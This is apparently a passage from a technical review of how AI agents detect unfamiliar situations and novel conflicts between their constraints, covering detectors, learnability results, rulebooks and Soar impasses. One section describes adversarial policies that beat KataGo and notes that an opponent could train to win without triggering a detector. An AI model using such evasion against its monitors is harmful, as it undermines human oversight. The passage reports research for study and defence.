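Confidence and disagreement reflect the policy more closely if developers calculate them from its own choices. Several policies trained on the same patrols might choose different merchants when four are under attack, and their disagreement would be a useful warning. But if training had taught all of them to turn for home with the sailor in sight, they would agree and the detector would give no warning.

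Some changes don't appear in any single input. In Haider and colleagues' robot experiment, each frame of the sliding box could look normal, so a detector would have to compare consecutive states to identify the movement.

### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images of the kind it was trained on, which is a problem for what had seemed the most principled score. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and measured the likelihood it gave to other images. New photographs of the same kind averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favour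 of the house numbers.

A detector that used this likelihood would have rated the house numbers as more familiar than the photographs. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing, and two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood than the house numbers.

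A point can have high density even though few examples lie near it. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 10 units away. An input at the centre would therefore have the highest likelihood but resemble hardly any training example. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap in likelihood between the two sets of images by the images' means and variances and the model's curvature. Detectors can test whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, rather than whether it is high. But "typical" has several definitions, and Li and colleagues object that these can lead to very different results and that the choice between them may be arbitrary.

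A more accurate generative model isn't necessarily a better detector. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, scores higher values as more unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.921, the best any detector can achieve here.

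The absurd model performs better because its score happens to vary along the direction that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). A generative model of the training data estimates only the denominator.

### What familiar data leave open

The missing numerator also makes OOD detection impossible to learn in general. Fang, Li and colleagues gave the first impossibility theorems, and some conditions under which detection can succeed, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

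They imagine a collection of possible worlds, each with its own distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A learning algorithm sees only familiar examples. If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs after deployment, the detector's overall error, or risk, is

R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs and R_out its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable if some algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available detector in every world in the collection, given enough data.

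No algorithm can do this if the collection contains every conceivable world. Suppose boats approached merchants at speeds up to 25 knots during training. In one world, a new kind of pirate always approaches at 20 to 25 knots, and if such pirates are common enough, the best detector raises an alarm at those speeds. In another world, the new pirates always go faster than 25 knots, and the best detector accepts every speed up to 25 knots. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the algorithm cannot learn the best detector in both.

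This example relies on an overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but detection may be impossible to learn even without one. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every case without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical use. The researchers are more optimistic about detecting unfamiliar images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. They conclude that different scenarios require different detectors.

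Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the earlier results are too pessimistic. The earlier definition of learnability requires a single amount of data to suffice for every world in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider a weaker definition, which lets the amount vary between worlds without an upper limit. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang's group. But detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by more than some known distance τ. The method accepts every input within τ of a training example and raises an alarm for the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the data accumulate.

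The reply helps explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images are often very different from the familiar ones. It is less encouraging for constraint conflicts, because a small change in the input can turn a routine situation into a conflict. The ship with enough fuel to go back 10 miles can rescue a sailor 9.9 miles behind it and still get home. If the sailor is 10.1 miles behind, it has to choose between rescuing the sailor and getting home. A detector that accepts inputs close to its training examples would accept both situations.

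### Near misses and newer results

Li and colleagues support their claim that common detectors test for the wrong thing by measuring how often these detectors fail. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scores based on the classifier's output had an average FPR95 above 60%. Detection was worse for a language network that classified the relation between two sentences. The network was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs, but the FPR95 was above 92% on one unfamiliar collection and above 95% on another, roughly what chance would give.

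They separated two causes of failure in feature-distance methods. First they trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar features, though a real detector would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. Even this classifier made errors on difficult image collections, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. Then they computed the Mahalanobis score using only the most useful directions in feature space, again using unfamiliar examples to choose them. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, so developers can't choose them in advance.

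In another of their tests, detection improved steadily as the researchers replaced the measured covariance with one that ignored correlations. In the radio example, though, the correlation was what revealed the strange combination. Correlations help when the novelty breaks them, but it is impossible to tell from the familiar data whether it will.

The usual remedies have similar limits. Disagreement within an ensemble should shrink as training data accumulate, because the networks converge on the same answers, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. When Li and colleagues approximated this kind of uncertainty for a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added data. Larger networks improve detection, but slowly. With the largest network they tested, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar features had an AUROC more than 5 percentage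 points below perfect on a difficult image collection.

Developers can also show the network some unfamiliar examples during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, finds that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to do better than others, but only if the data are accurate and complete. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outside images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. An agent trained this way might recognise more new objects but steer worse under an orange sky.

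Some apparent failures are caused by errors in the test. According to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the "unfamiliar" images in one benchmark included a category on which the network had been trained. A detector scored 0.326, worse than guessing, and 0.911 after the researchers corrected the procedure. They still consider their finding complementary to Li's, because they also found a gap between detectors with and without access to unfamiliar examples.

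The main difficulty is still that new inputs can resemble the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers that were each trained on a single kind of image, such as pictures of clothing. A Mahalanobis detector built on a separate teacher network had an FPR95 of 1.09% for images of other kinds. For new categories of the same kind, such as an unknown garment, the FPR95 was 81.21%, where an uninformative score would give 95%. The researchers' own training method improved detection in both settings, but they still call the second "largely unsolved". Many novel conflicts would fall in the second setting, because a ship can meet one among the same boats and in the same waters that it saw in training.

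## Tests on sequences of states and actions

An agent's inputs arrive in sequence, and each state usually resembles the one before. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) stresses that every action also alters the next state and therefore the inputs that follow. For example, a patrol ship that turns towards one merchant ship will mostly observe that ship for the next hour. An image classifier's answer to one picture, by contrast, has no effect on which picture it receives next.

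The world can also begin to respond differently to an agent's actions while each observation still looks normal. If a ship's rudder loses half its effect, the ship's headings and speeds are still familiar, but the same rudder command turns it less than before. Many detectors for agents therefore score a transition (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), made up of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. Others score a longer sequence of states.

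### Doubt in the policy and its values

The simplest tests use quantities that the agent already computes. Many policies assign a probability to each possible action. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) propose PEOC, which uses the entropy of these probabilities as the score. They reason that training concentrates the probability on a few actions in familiar states, so high entropy should indicate an unfamiliar state.

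One test of policy entropy as a sign of unfamiliar states used CoinRun, a game that generates new levels in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Each agent trained on four levels, and states from unrestricted new levels counted as unfamiliar. Eight of 40 training runs produced an agent that reached the maximum score. The entropy of these agents' final policies gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.76. Snapshots of the same agents after a single training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78.

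The detector became less reliable as the agent learned to play. A likely reason is that the finished policies were decisive on new levels too. This would be harmless if they chose the right actions, but dangerous if they ran confidently into a pit. The AUROC cannot distinguish these cases because it counts every state from the new levels as one to detect.

A related test uses the agent's estimates of value. In many reinforcement-learning methods, a network learns Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents UBOOD, a method that gives this network ten outputs and can train each on a different random part of the data. The score is the variance of the ten estimates. UBOOD raises an alarm when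 the score exceeds its training average by more than one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar situations would trigger an alarm.

After training, they altered two simple environments by increasing amounts. The ensemble detected the changes reliably, and its accuracy rose with their size. Its uncertainty also rose as the agent's reward fell, which makes it more useful as a warning of failure. A version that estimated uncertainty by switching off random neurons did not work. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three uncertainty methods under altered physics and corrupted images, and ensembles also did best there.

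UBOOD works only with agents that estimate values for a fixed list of actions, so it does not suit a robot arm that can apply any force within a range. It also measures only whether the agent has learned an action's value. If the rudder fails and the learned value is no longer correct, ten estimates can still agree on it.

### Errors in predicting the next state

The group behind the robot-arm experiment had earlier built a detector that checks whether the world still responds as it did in training. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call it PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It works as follows:

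1. Developers run the trained policy in its normal environment and record the transitions.
2. They train five networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network gives a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state.
3. During deployment, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in total.
4. The agent acts, and the detector compares each prediction ŝ with the state s_{t+1} that actually follows.

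The score is the smallest error among the 1,000 predictions:

u = min (1/n) Σ_i (ŝ_i − s_{t+1,i})²,

where n is the number of features. One accurate prediction is enough for a low score, because it means that the transition was a plausible outcome under the original dynamics.

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, running on two legs, and reaching and pushing with a robot arm. They changed the mass of the body, applied a constant force to it, or distorted the agent's actions. PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe disturbances. A simpler detector, which measured the distance to the nearest recorded transitions, matched PEDM on the running task but scored only 0.65 on the pole task.

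With disturbances of about 1%, PEDM's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.58, roughly chance. Haider and colleagues consider these misses tolerable because the policies lost at most 1% of their reward. PEDM detected the severe disturbances to the pole with an AUROC of 0.96. Because the policy could correct for these disturbances and lost only about 2% of its reward, an agent that stopped at every such alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

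*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method based on transition estimation. An ensemble of conditional variational autoencoders, a type of generative model, learns the distribution of next states for a given state and action. A transition that the models reconstruct poorly gets a high score. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out familiar examples in a way that guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms.

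The usual conformal guarantee holds for any data distribution, but it requires new examples of familiar situations to be interchangeable with the held-out ones. Successive moments of one voyage depend on each other, so developers have to justify that assumption. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many novel situations the test misses. Aljaafari and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to how well the generative models fit and reconstruct the transitions.

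### Patterns over several steps

A disturbance can be slight at each step and still do harm because it persists. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes the same kind of error in one reading after another. They imitate such errors with noise that depends on its own past:

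Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is fresh random noise and φ controls how much of the last error carries over. They trained agents with ordinary noise, then made the noise correlated partway through an episode while keeping its magnitude the same. Only the pattern over time changed.

PEDM did little better than chance. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when the noise affected the underlying state. In a test where the agent observed only the noise, its average AUROC was 0.51.

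Their own detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten values of each state variable and calculates hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes the results to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random until each point is separated from the rest and treats points that need few splits as unusual. DEXTER then averages the scores for all variables. In the noise-only test, its AUROC was 0.89 when each error depended on the previous one, and 0.83 when it depended on the one before that.

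The result reversed on the kinds of disturbance that Haider's group had used. For severe disturbances of these kinds in the pole and reaching tasks, PEDM scored at least 0.90 in nine of ten cases, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.73. In nine of the ten, DEXTER did worse on the severe version than on the minor one. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute its weakness to the time it needs to fill a window. That could explain late alarms, but it hardly explains why DEXTER recognised larger disturbances less well than smaller ones.

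They suggest combining the two detectors. Even then, DEXTER would examine each variable separately, so it could not detect a change in the usual relation between two variables if each still behaved normally.

DEEDEE, by Aljaafari and colleagues, keeps DEXTER's isolation forests but replaces its hundreds of statistics with two. One is the mean of the window. The other measures how similar the latest value is to the rest:

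k = c · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the others, and c and σ set the scale. A steady reading gives a k close to c, and a sudden jump brings it close to zero. The researchers report that accuracy rose by about five percentage points on average over strong alternatives, with roughly 600 times less computation. They infer that many kinds of anomaly leave their mark on a few simple statistics. Another possibility is that researchers tend to build benchmarks from disturbances that do so.

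### Comparing a transition with its reversal

A large prediction error is ambiguous. The transition may be abnormal, or it may be one that is always hard to predict, such as a robot's foot striking the ground. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two with a second model that works backwards. The forward model q_f estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and action. The reverse model q_r estimates how likely the current state is, given the next state and the same action. Their detector, ACTI, computes

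i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should largely cancel out. ACTI then measures how far i_t is from its normal value at that point in an episode,

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation at time step t in undisturbed episodes. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

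ACTI had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors across six simulated environments, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It also scored a transition in 1.7 microseconds, compared with 222 for PEDM. Without its reverse model, but with otherwise the same processing, ACTI had practically the same AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner. The researchers recommend this version, which uses only the forward model.

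Most of the improvement came from simpler choices. At a middle level of disturbance, averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step added 0.040 to the AUROC, and correcting for the time step added 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action added 0.010 across all levels. This gain may be small because the policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so the action added little information.

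The correction for the time step works only if episodes start alike and follow the same schedule. A ship on patrol for weeks has no normal profile for its 300th minute, so its developers would need another way to account for the phases of a voyage.

### How the detectors compare

Detector scores drift during an episode even when nothing is wrong. For example, a model may predict free flight well but contact with the ground badly. Many earlier tests, including those of PEDM and DEXTER, introduced a disturbance partway through an episode and compared the scores before and after it. This comparison can mistake drift for detection of the disturbance. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. In the pole task, the unusual opening moments pushed the AUROC of some detectors as low as 0.23 for minor disturbances.

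Mittag and colleagues instead ran an undisturbed copy of every episode from the same random seed and compared the two at the same time steps. One of their detectors measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. Its AUROC was 0.90 under the usual comparison and 0.54 under theirs.

Their benchmark uses LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that fires one of three engines or none. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and introduced nine disturbances a third of the way through new episodes, 334 steps before the end. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for seven of these disturbances. Its delay is the average number of steps from the disturbance to its first alarm, and 334 means it never raised an alarm.

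| Disturbance | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Every movement amplified | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movement amplified gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
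| Movement amplified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its scores were usually higher in a disturbed episode than in the matching undisturbed one, but they seldom crossed the threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal data. In the later study of six environments, Mittag and colleagues used a threshold that 5% of normal scores exceed. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps and ACTI's was 11.1, though the disturbances also differed from those in the earlier study.

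Even these short delays are less impressive than they look, because the detectors also raised an alarm on about 5% of undisturbed steps, or about 50 steps in an episode of 1,000. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would give its first alarm about 20 steps after a disturbance began, and the benchmark would count that as a detection.

The high averages in the later study also come mostly from easier disturbances. Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each disturbance before running any detector, and excluded disturbances whose effects they could not control properly. The procedure is fair, but only four of the nine disturbances qualified in all six environments. Three of those altered the recorded observations, and the fourth was a stuck control. Late readings, one of the hardest disturbances in LunarLander, qualified in only two environments, and ACTI's AUROC for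 them was about 0.68 in both.

In all these benchmarks, the disturbances are faults or changes in sensors, controls or physics, not clashes between constraints. The results therefore measure how well detectors recognise a damaged ship or a changed sea, but not how often they would recognise that two of the ship's duties conflict.

### Before or after the action

PEDM needs to know what the agent's action led to, so it cannot raise an alarm about a transition until the agent has acted. ACTI has the same limitation. A novel conflict calls for recognition before the agent commits itself, and the detectors that can act that early use less information. The later study by Mittag and colleagues allows a comparison, since it ran all of them on the same four disturbances:

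| What the detector uses | Earliest alarm | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Before the agent chooses an action | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 |
| Current state and intended action | Before the agent acts | Mahalanobis distance for the pair | 0.862 |
| Predicted outcomes of the intended action | Before the agent acts | Disagreement between predictions | 0.864 |
| Completed transition | After the agent acts | PEDM | 0.917 |
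| Several completed transitions | After the agent acts | ACTI | 0.958 |

Waiting for the outcome improves detection. The improvement was much larger in the experiments by Haider and colleagues, where the disturbances affected the dynamics instead of the readings. Haider and colleagues computed two scores from the same five networks: the prediction error, which requires the outcome, and the variance of the predictions, which the detector can compute beforehand. The error gave an AUROC of 0.96 on the pole and 0.89 on the reaching task, while the variance gave 0.49 and 0.48, no better than guessing. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states.

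Some faults are also undetectable before the agent acts, however good the network is. If a rudder jams while the ship is sailing straight, the state and the intended turn may be identical to thousands from training. In that case, no function of the two can detect the fault before the ship tries to turn. A captain who suspects a fault can make a small turn as a test, but there is no similar low-risk test for a decision to leave one merchant and protect another.

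An alarm raised after an action may still come in time, because that action may not be the one that matters. Suppose pirate boats converge on four merchant vessels while the ship is on routine patrol. If the detector's model includes the movements of other vessels, their change of course may produce large prediction errors before the ship turns towards any of them. Whether the alarm is useful then depends on the delay. If one time step were a minute, ACTI's average delay of 11 steps would take up more than a third of a 30-minute attack.

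Many conflicts do not change the dynamics. When command orders the ship home while a sailor is in the water, the engines, rudder and sea behave as usual. The ship can turn for port and every transition will match the forecast, so PEDM has no prediction error to detect. Prediction error measures whether an action had its usual effect, not whether that effect was the right one to aim for.

Predicted outcomes are more promising here if the agent checks whether a forecast state breaks one of its orders, rather than how far its forecasts disagree. This requires orders in a form the agent can check and forecasts that extend far enough ahead. Haider and colleagues note that learned dynamics models predict well over short periods but deteriorate badly over longer ones, which is why their detector looks only one step ahead.

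### An opponent that chooses the position

An opponent can search for situations that a policy misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to do this against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat them. In the best-known attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to recognise the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

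Go has fixed rules, so a model of how the board responds to a move would make no errors during such a game. Only the opponent's choice of moves or the position itself could be surprising. The state-and-action test in the table above is meant for cases like this, where an agent reaches an unfamiliar situation but each transition remains predictable. Adding that test to ACTI brought no overall improvement, and in LunarLander it slightly lowered the AUROC for altered dynamics. However, none of the disturbances in that study came from an opponent.

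The pirates who launch four simultaneous attacks similarly exploit an unfamiliar combination. They would have reason to repeat whatever worked, so an unfamiliar situation may not stay rare after the first success.

Training Go programs on known attacks has not protected them from new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. An opponent could presumably also train to win without triggering a detector.

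## Finding a conflict by checking constraints and plans

An agent can also look for a conflict directly, by comparing its constraints with its options. If it can reason about both an order to return and a duty of rescue, it can find the clash between them without any statistics. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the constraints that apply in the current situation.
2. List the available courses of action.
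3. Predict the outcome of each course.
4. Mark the constraints that each outcome violates.
5. If every course violates at least one constraint, there is a conflict.
6. If there is a conflict, look for a stored resolution. The conflict is novel if no stored resolution applies, or if the one that applies picks an unacceptable course.

Jones and colleagues consider the knowledge behind the first four steps necessary for complying with constraints at all.

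For the four simultaneous pirate attacks, the procedure gives this table:

| Course of action | Protect A | Protect B | Protect C | Protect D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | Satisfied | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Go to B | Violated | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Go to C | Violated | Violated | Satisfied | Violated |
| Go to D | Violated | Violated | Violated | Satisfied |
| Continue the patrol | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

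Every row contains a violation, so the ship faces a conflict. If it has only encountered single attacks, it has no stored resolution and the conflict is novel. Ranking the constraints would not resolve the conflict, because the four columns have equal rank.

A full table would also include plans to visit several merchants in turn. There are 64 ways to visit one or more of four merchants in some order. In this scenario the ship cannot reach a second merchant in time, so each of these plans has the same entries as the plan to visit only its first merchant. If the attacks were slow and close together, the row for visiting all four would contain no violation and the agent would raise no alarm, whereas a detector that only counts attacks would still raise one.

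Mistakes in the table have predictable effects. Let V(a, c) be 1 if course a violates constraint c and 0 otherwise. A conflict exists when

min_a Σ_c V(a, c) ≥ 1.

Adding an action (a row) never raises the minimum, and adding a constraint (a column) never lowers it. So overlooking an action can only cause a false alarm, and overlooking a constraint can only cause a missed conflict. A wrong forecast can cause either error.

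When outcomes are uncertain, someone must also decide how much risk counts as a violation. Suppose a course of action has a 5% chance of violating each of three constraints, and the three risks are independent. The chance that it violates at least one is about 14%. The course is therefore acceptable under a 10% limit on the risk for each constraint, but not under a 10% limit on the total risk.

### Clashes among the rules

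Developers can find some conflicts before deployment by checking the rules for contradictions. Researchers usually divide norms for artificial agents into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives the example of Andy, a retail worker who must share information about a joint project with another company but must not disclose confidential information to other companies' employees. A permission can remove an obligation, as when Andy gets a day off. An agent that overlooks such an exception may find a conflict where there is none.

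A common test for conflict is whether the agent can comply with all the norms at once. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) describes how the developer writes, for each norm, a statement that is true if the agent complies. The norms conflict if the statements cannot all be true together. A permission needs two statements, because the agent can comply with it by using it or not using it. For example, a permission to bid in an auction conflicts with a prohibition on bidding only if the agent chooses to bid.

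Two norms can conflict even if they mention different behaviour. An order to report hourly by radio conflicts with an order not to transmit, because reporting by radio involves transmitting. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) presents a logic that finds such indirect conflicts by using what one behaviour or context implies about another. It contrasts this with an earlier algorithm by Da Silva and Zahn, which looks for conflicts between two norms and rewrites the norms, although a long chain of such edits is hard to maintain.

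Checking two norms at a time can also miss a contradiction. Suppose the ship must report every hour, send reports only by radio, and keep radio silence. It can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three. Without the radio-only rule, for instance, it could report by signal lamp. Developers would have to test the whole set together.

One difficulty is getting norms into a form that a program can test. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a semi-automatic tool by Aires and colleagues that extracts norms from contracts written in ordinary language. The tool then classifies potential conflicts, for example as a clash between an obligation and a prohibition.

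Even a perfect test of the rules alone would miss many situational conflicts. One of Andy's norms is to answer the phone immediately when a customer calls. The norm is consistent, but he cannot comply with it if two customers call on separate phones at once. The duty to protect merchants has the same problem. To find the conflict, the agent has to add facts about the situation, such as where the merchants are and how fast the ship can travel.

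### Priority orders

Rulebooks combine rules with forecasts. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and describe them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that gives a violation score to a possible outcome, which for a car includes the movements of everyone around it. A score of 0 means full compliance. For example, a speed-limit rule can count the seconds the car spends above the limit.

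Developers then rank the rules, but they may leave some pairs unranked or give several rules equal rank. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better. In one example, a car can choose among four paths near an obstacle:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle |
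|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes |
| b | No | No | Yes |
| c | No | Yes | No |
| d | No | Yes | No |

Every path breaks a rule, so this is a constraint conflict. The paths get longer from a to d, and path length has the lowest priority. If getting past the obstacle has the highest priority, path a is the worst. Path c is better than d because it is shorter. The choice between b and c depends on whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping a distance. If developers have not ranked these two rules, the rulebook does not rank b and c either.

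Censi and colleagues see leaving some rules unranked as an advantage, because engineers are then free to settle details that nobody cares about. But it complicates recognising novel conflicts, because a missing ranking may mean either that developers considered two rules and had no preference or that they never considered them together.

The planner needs a definite answer, so developers resolve these ambiguities until the rulebook ranks all outcomes. Censi and colleagues deliberately use "no concept of infeasibility", so the car must choose the least bad outcome even when all of them are bad. The car can therefore resolve a conflict without signalling that one occurred.

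A conflict signal would not be hard to add, because the planner already calculates the necessary violation scores. Under the definition above, an outcome that complies with every rule is always better than one that breaks a rule. So if the best outcome has a violation score above 0, every available outcome breaks a rule and there is a conflict. The test has to ignore quantities such as path length, which are never 0, and it works only if those quantities have lower priority than the real constraints.

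For the four pirate attacks, ranking the duties equally doesn't determine where the ship should go. Going to A is worse for B, and vice versa, so neither outcome is at least as good as the other. *Rules of the Road* (2020) describes a related scheme that prefers the action satisfying the most rules in the highest tier. That scheme would also produce a tie, because each interdiction satisfies one duty.

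Developers can break such ties if they foresee them. Censi and colleagues let them merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. If each rule's score were the expected loss of ransom at one merchant, choosing the smallest sum would mean choosing the course with the greatest marginal gain, which was the best strategy in the simulations by Jones and colleagues. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead compares the largest violation among rules of equal rank. Suppose the ransoms are 5, 3, 2 and 1 million dollars and the score is the ransom lost. If the ship saves the merchant with the highest ransom, the largest loss is 3 million, whereas any other choice makes it 5 million. The ship would therefore go to the merchant with the highest ransom, a strategy that did worse in the simulations.

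Jones and colleagues say that rulebooks are sensitive only to conflicts in which the rules contradict each other. This seems too harsh. In an example from Censi's group, a car must cross a double line to avoid a collision. The rules against crossing the line and against colliding are compatible on an empty road and conflict only because of the obstacle. Jones and colleagues object more convincingly that a fixed hierarchy cannot express every preference that depends on context or help the agent compose a new action.

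### When knowledge does not settle the choice

An agent can also recognise that it does not know what to do. Soar, a general architecture for AI agents dating from the early 1980s, has a mechanism for this, which Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*. A Soar agent chooses among operators, which are actions or steps of reasoning. Some rules propose operators and others create preferences among them. A fixed procedure then tries to select one. If it cannot, Soar registers an impasse and opens a substate, a separate workspace for resolving the problem.

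Whether the four attacks cause an impasse depends on how developers have written the agent's knowledge. The Soar manual describes how the procedure treats each kind of preference, with these results for the patrol ship:

| What the rules provide | Result |
|---|---|
| All four courses are acceptable, with no comparison | Tie impasse |
| The comparisons form a circle, so every course is worse than another | Conflict impasse |
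| All four courses are required | Constraint-failure impasse |
| There is no proposal | No-change impasse |
| There is only one proposal | The agent selects it |
| All four courses are marked as equally good | The agent picks one at random |
| Each course has a learned numerical value | The agent picks one using the values |

The constraint-failure impasse is closest to a conflict between duties. It arises when the rules require more than one operator, or both require and prohibit the same one. To resolve it, the agent has to make some of the conflicting preferences lapse, because adding another preference does not help. Similarly, a captain has to accept that three of the four duties will go unfulfilled.

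The impasse also comes early enough, because Soar selects an operator before sending any command to the outside world. In the substate, the agent can use internal models to imagine the result of each option, search its memory or ask for advice. In the Soar tutorial, the agent evaluates the tied operators one by one. If time is short, the agent can settle for an imperfect or even random decision.

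Many impasses don't involve conflicting constraints. Two equally good routes to port can cause a tie. Soar also uses impasses to break large tasks into smaller ones. For example, if a robot selects "fetch" and has no rule that performs it directly, the impasse prompts it to find the object, go to it and pick it up. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes simulated pilots with more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten levels deep. An operator who received an alarm for every impasse would soon ignore the alarms. The type of impasse helps separate routine cases from conflicts, but the agent would still need to check for violations.

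Learning can remove impasses that the agent still needs. When a Soar agent resolves an impasse, a process called chunking turns the reasoning into a rule that prevents the same impasse next time. The rule's conditions are the facts that the reasoning used. Suppose the ship once decided to protect the more valuable of two merchants without considering water cannons. The new rule will have no condition about water cannons, so it will still apply after the memo announces them.

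Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Laird explains that Soar uses learned values only when its other preferences do not settle a choice. This reduces the risk of dangerous behaviour, because learned values cannot override an explicit rule against a collision. But they also settle choices that would otherwise have caused an impasse, even if the agent's training did not cover the situation.

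### Comparing the plan with events

In goal-driven autonomy, an agent detects problems by comparing what it observes with what its plan led it to expect. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the model, in which a planner produces a series of actions and the states expected during their execution. When observations differ from these expectations, the agent looks for an explanation and considers which goal to pursue. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) used this model in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, which introduced ARTUE, an agent that responds to unexpected events by reconsidering its goals. They report that ARTUE performed well in a complex environment and that each of its components contributed to the result.

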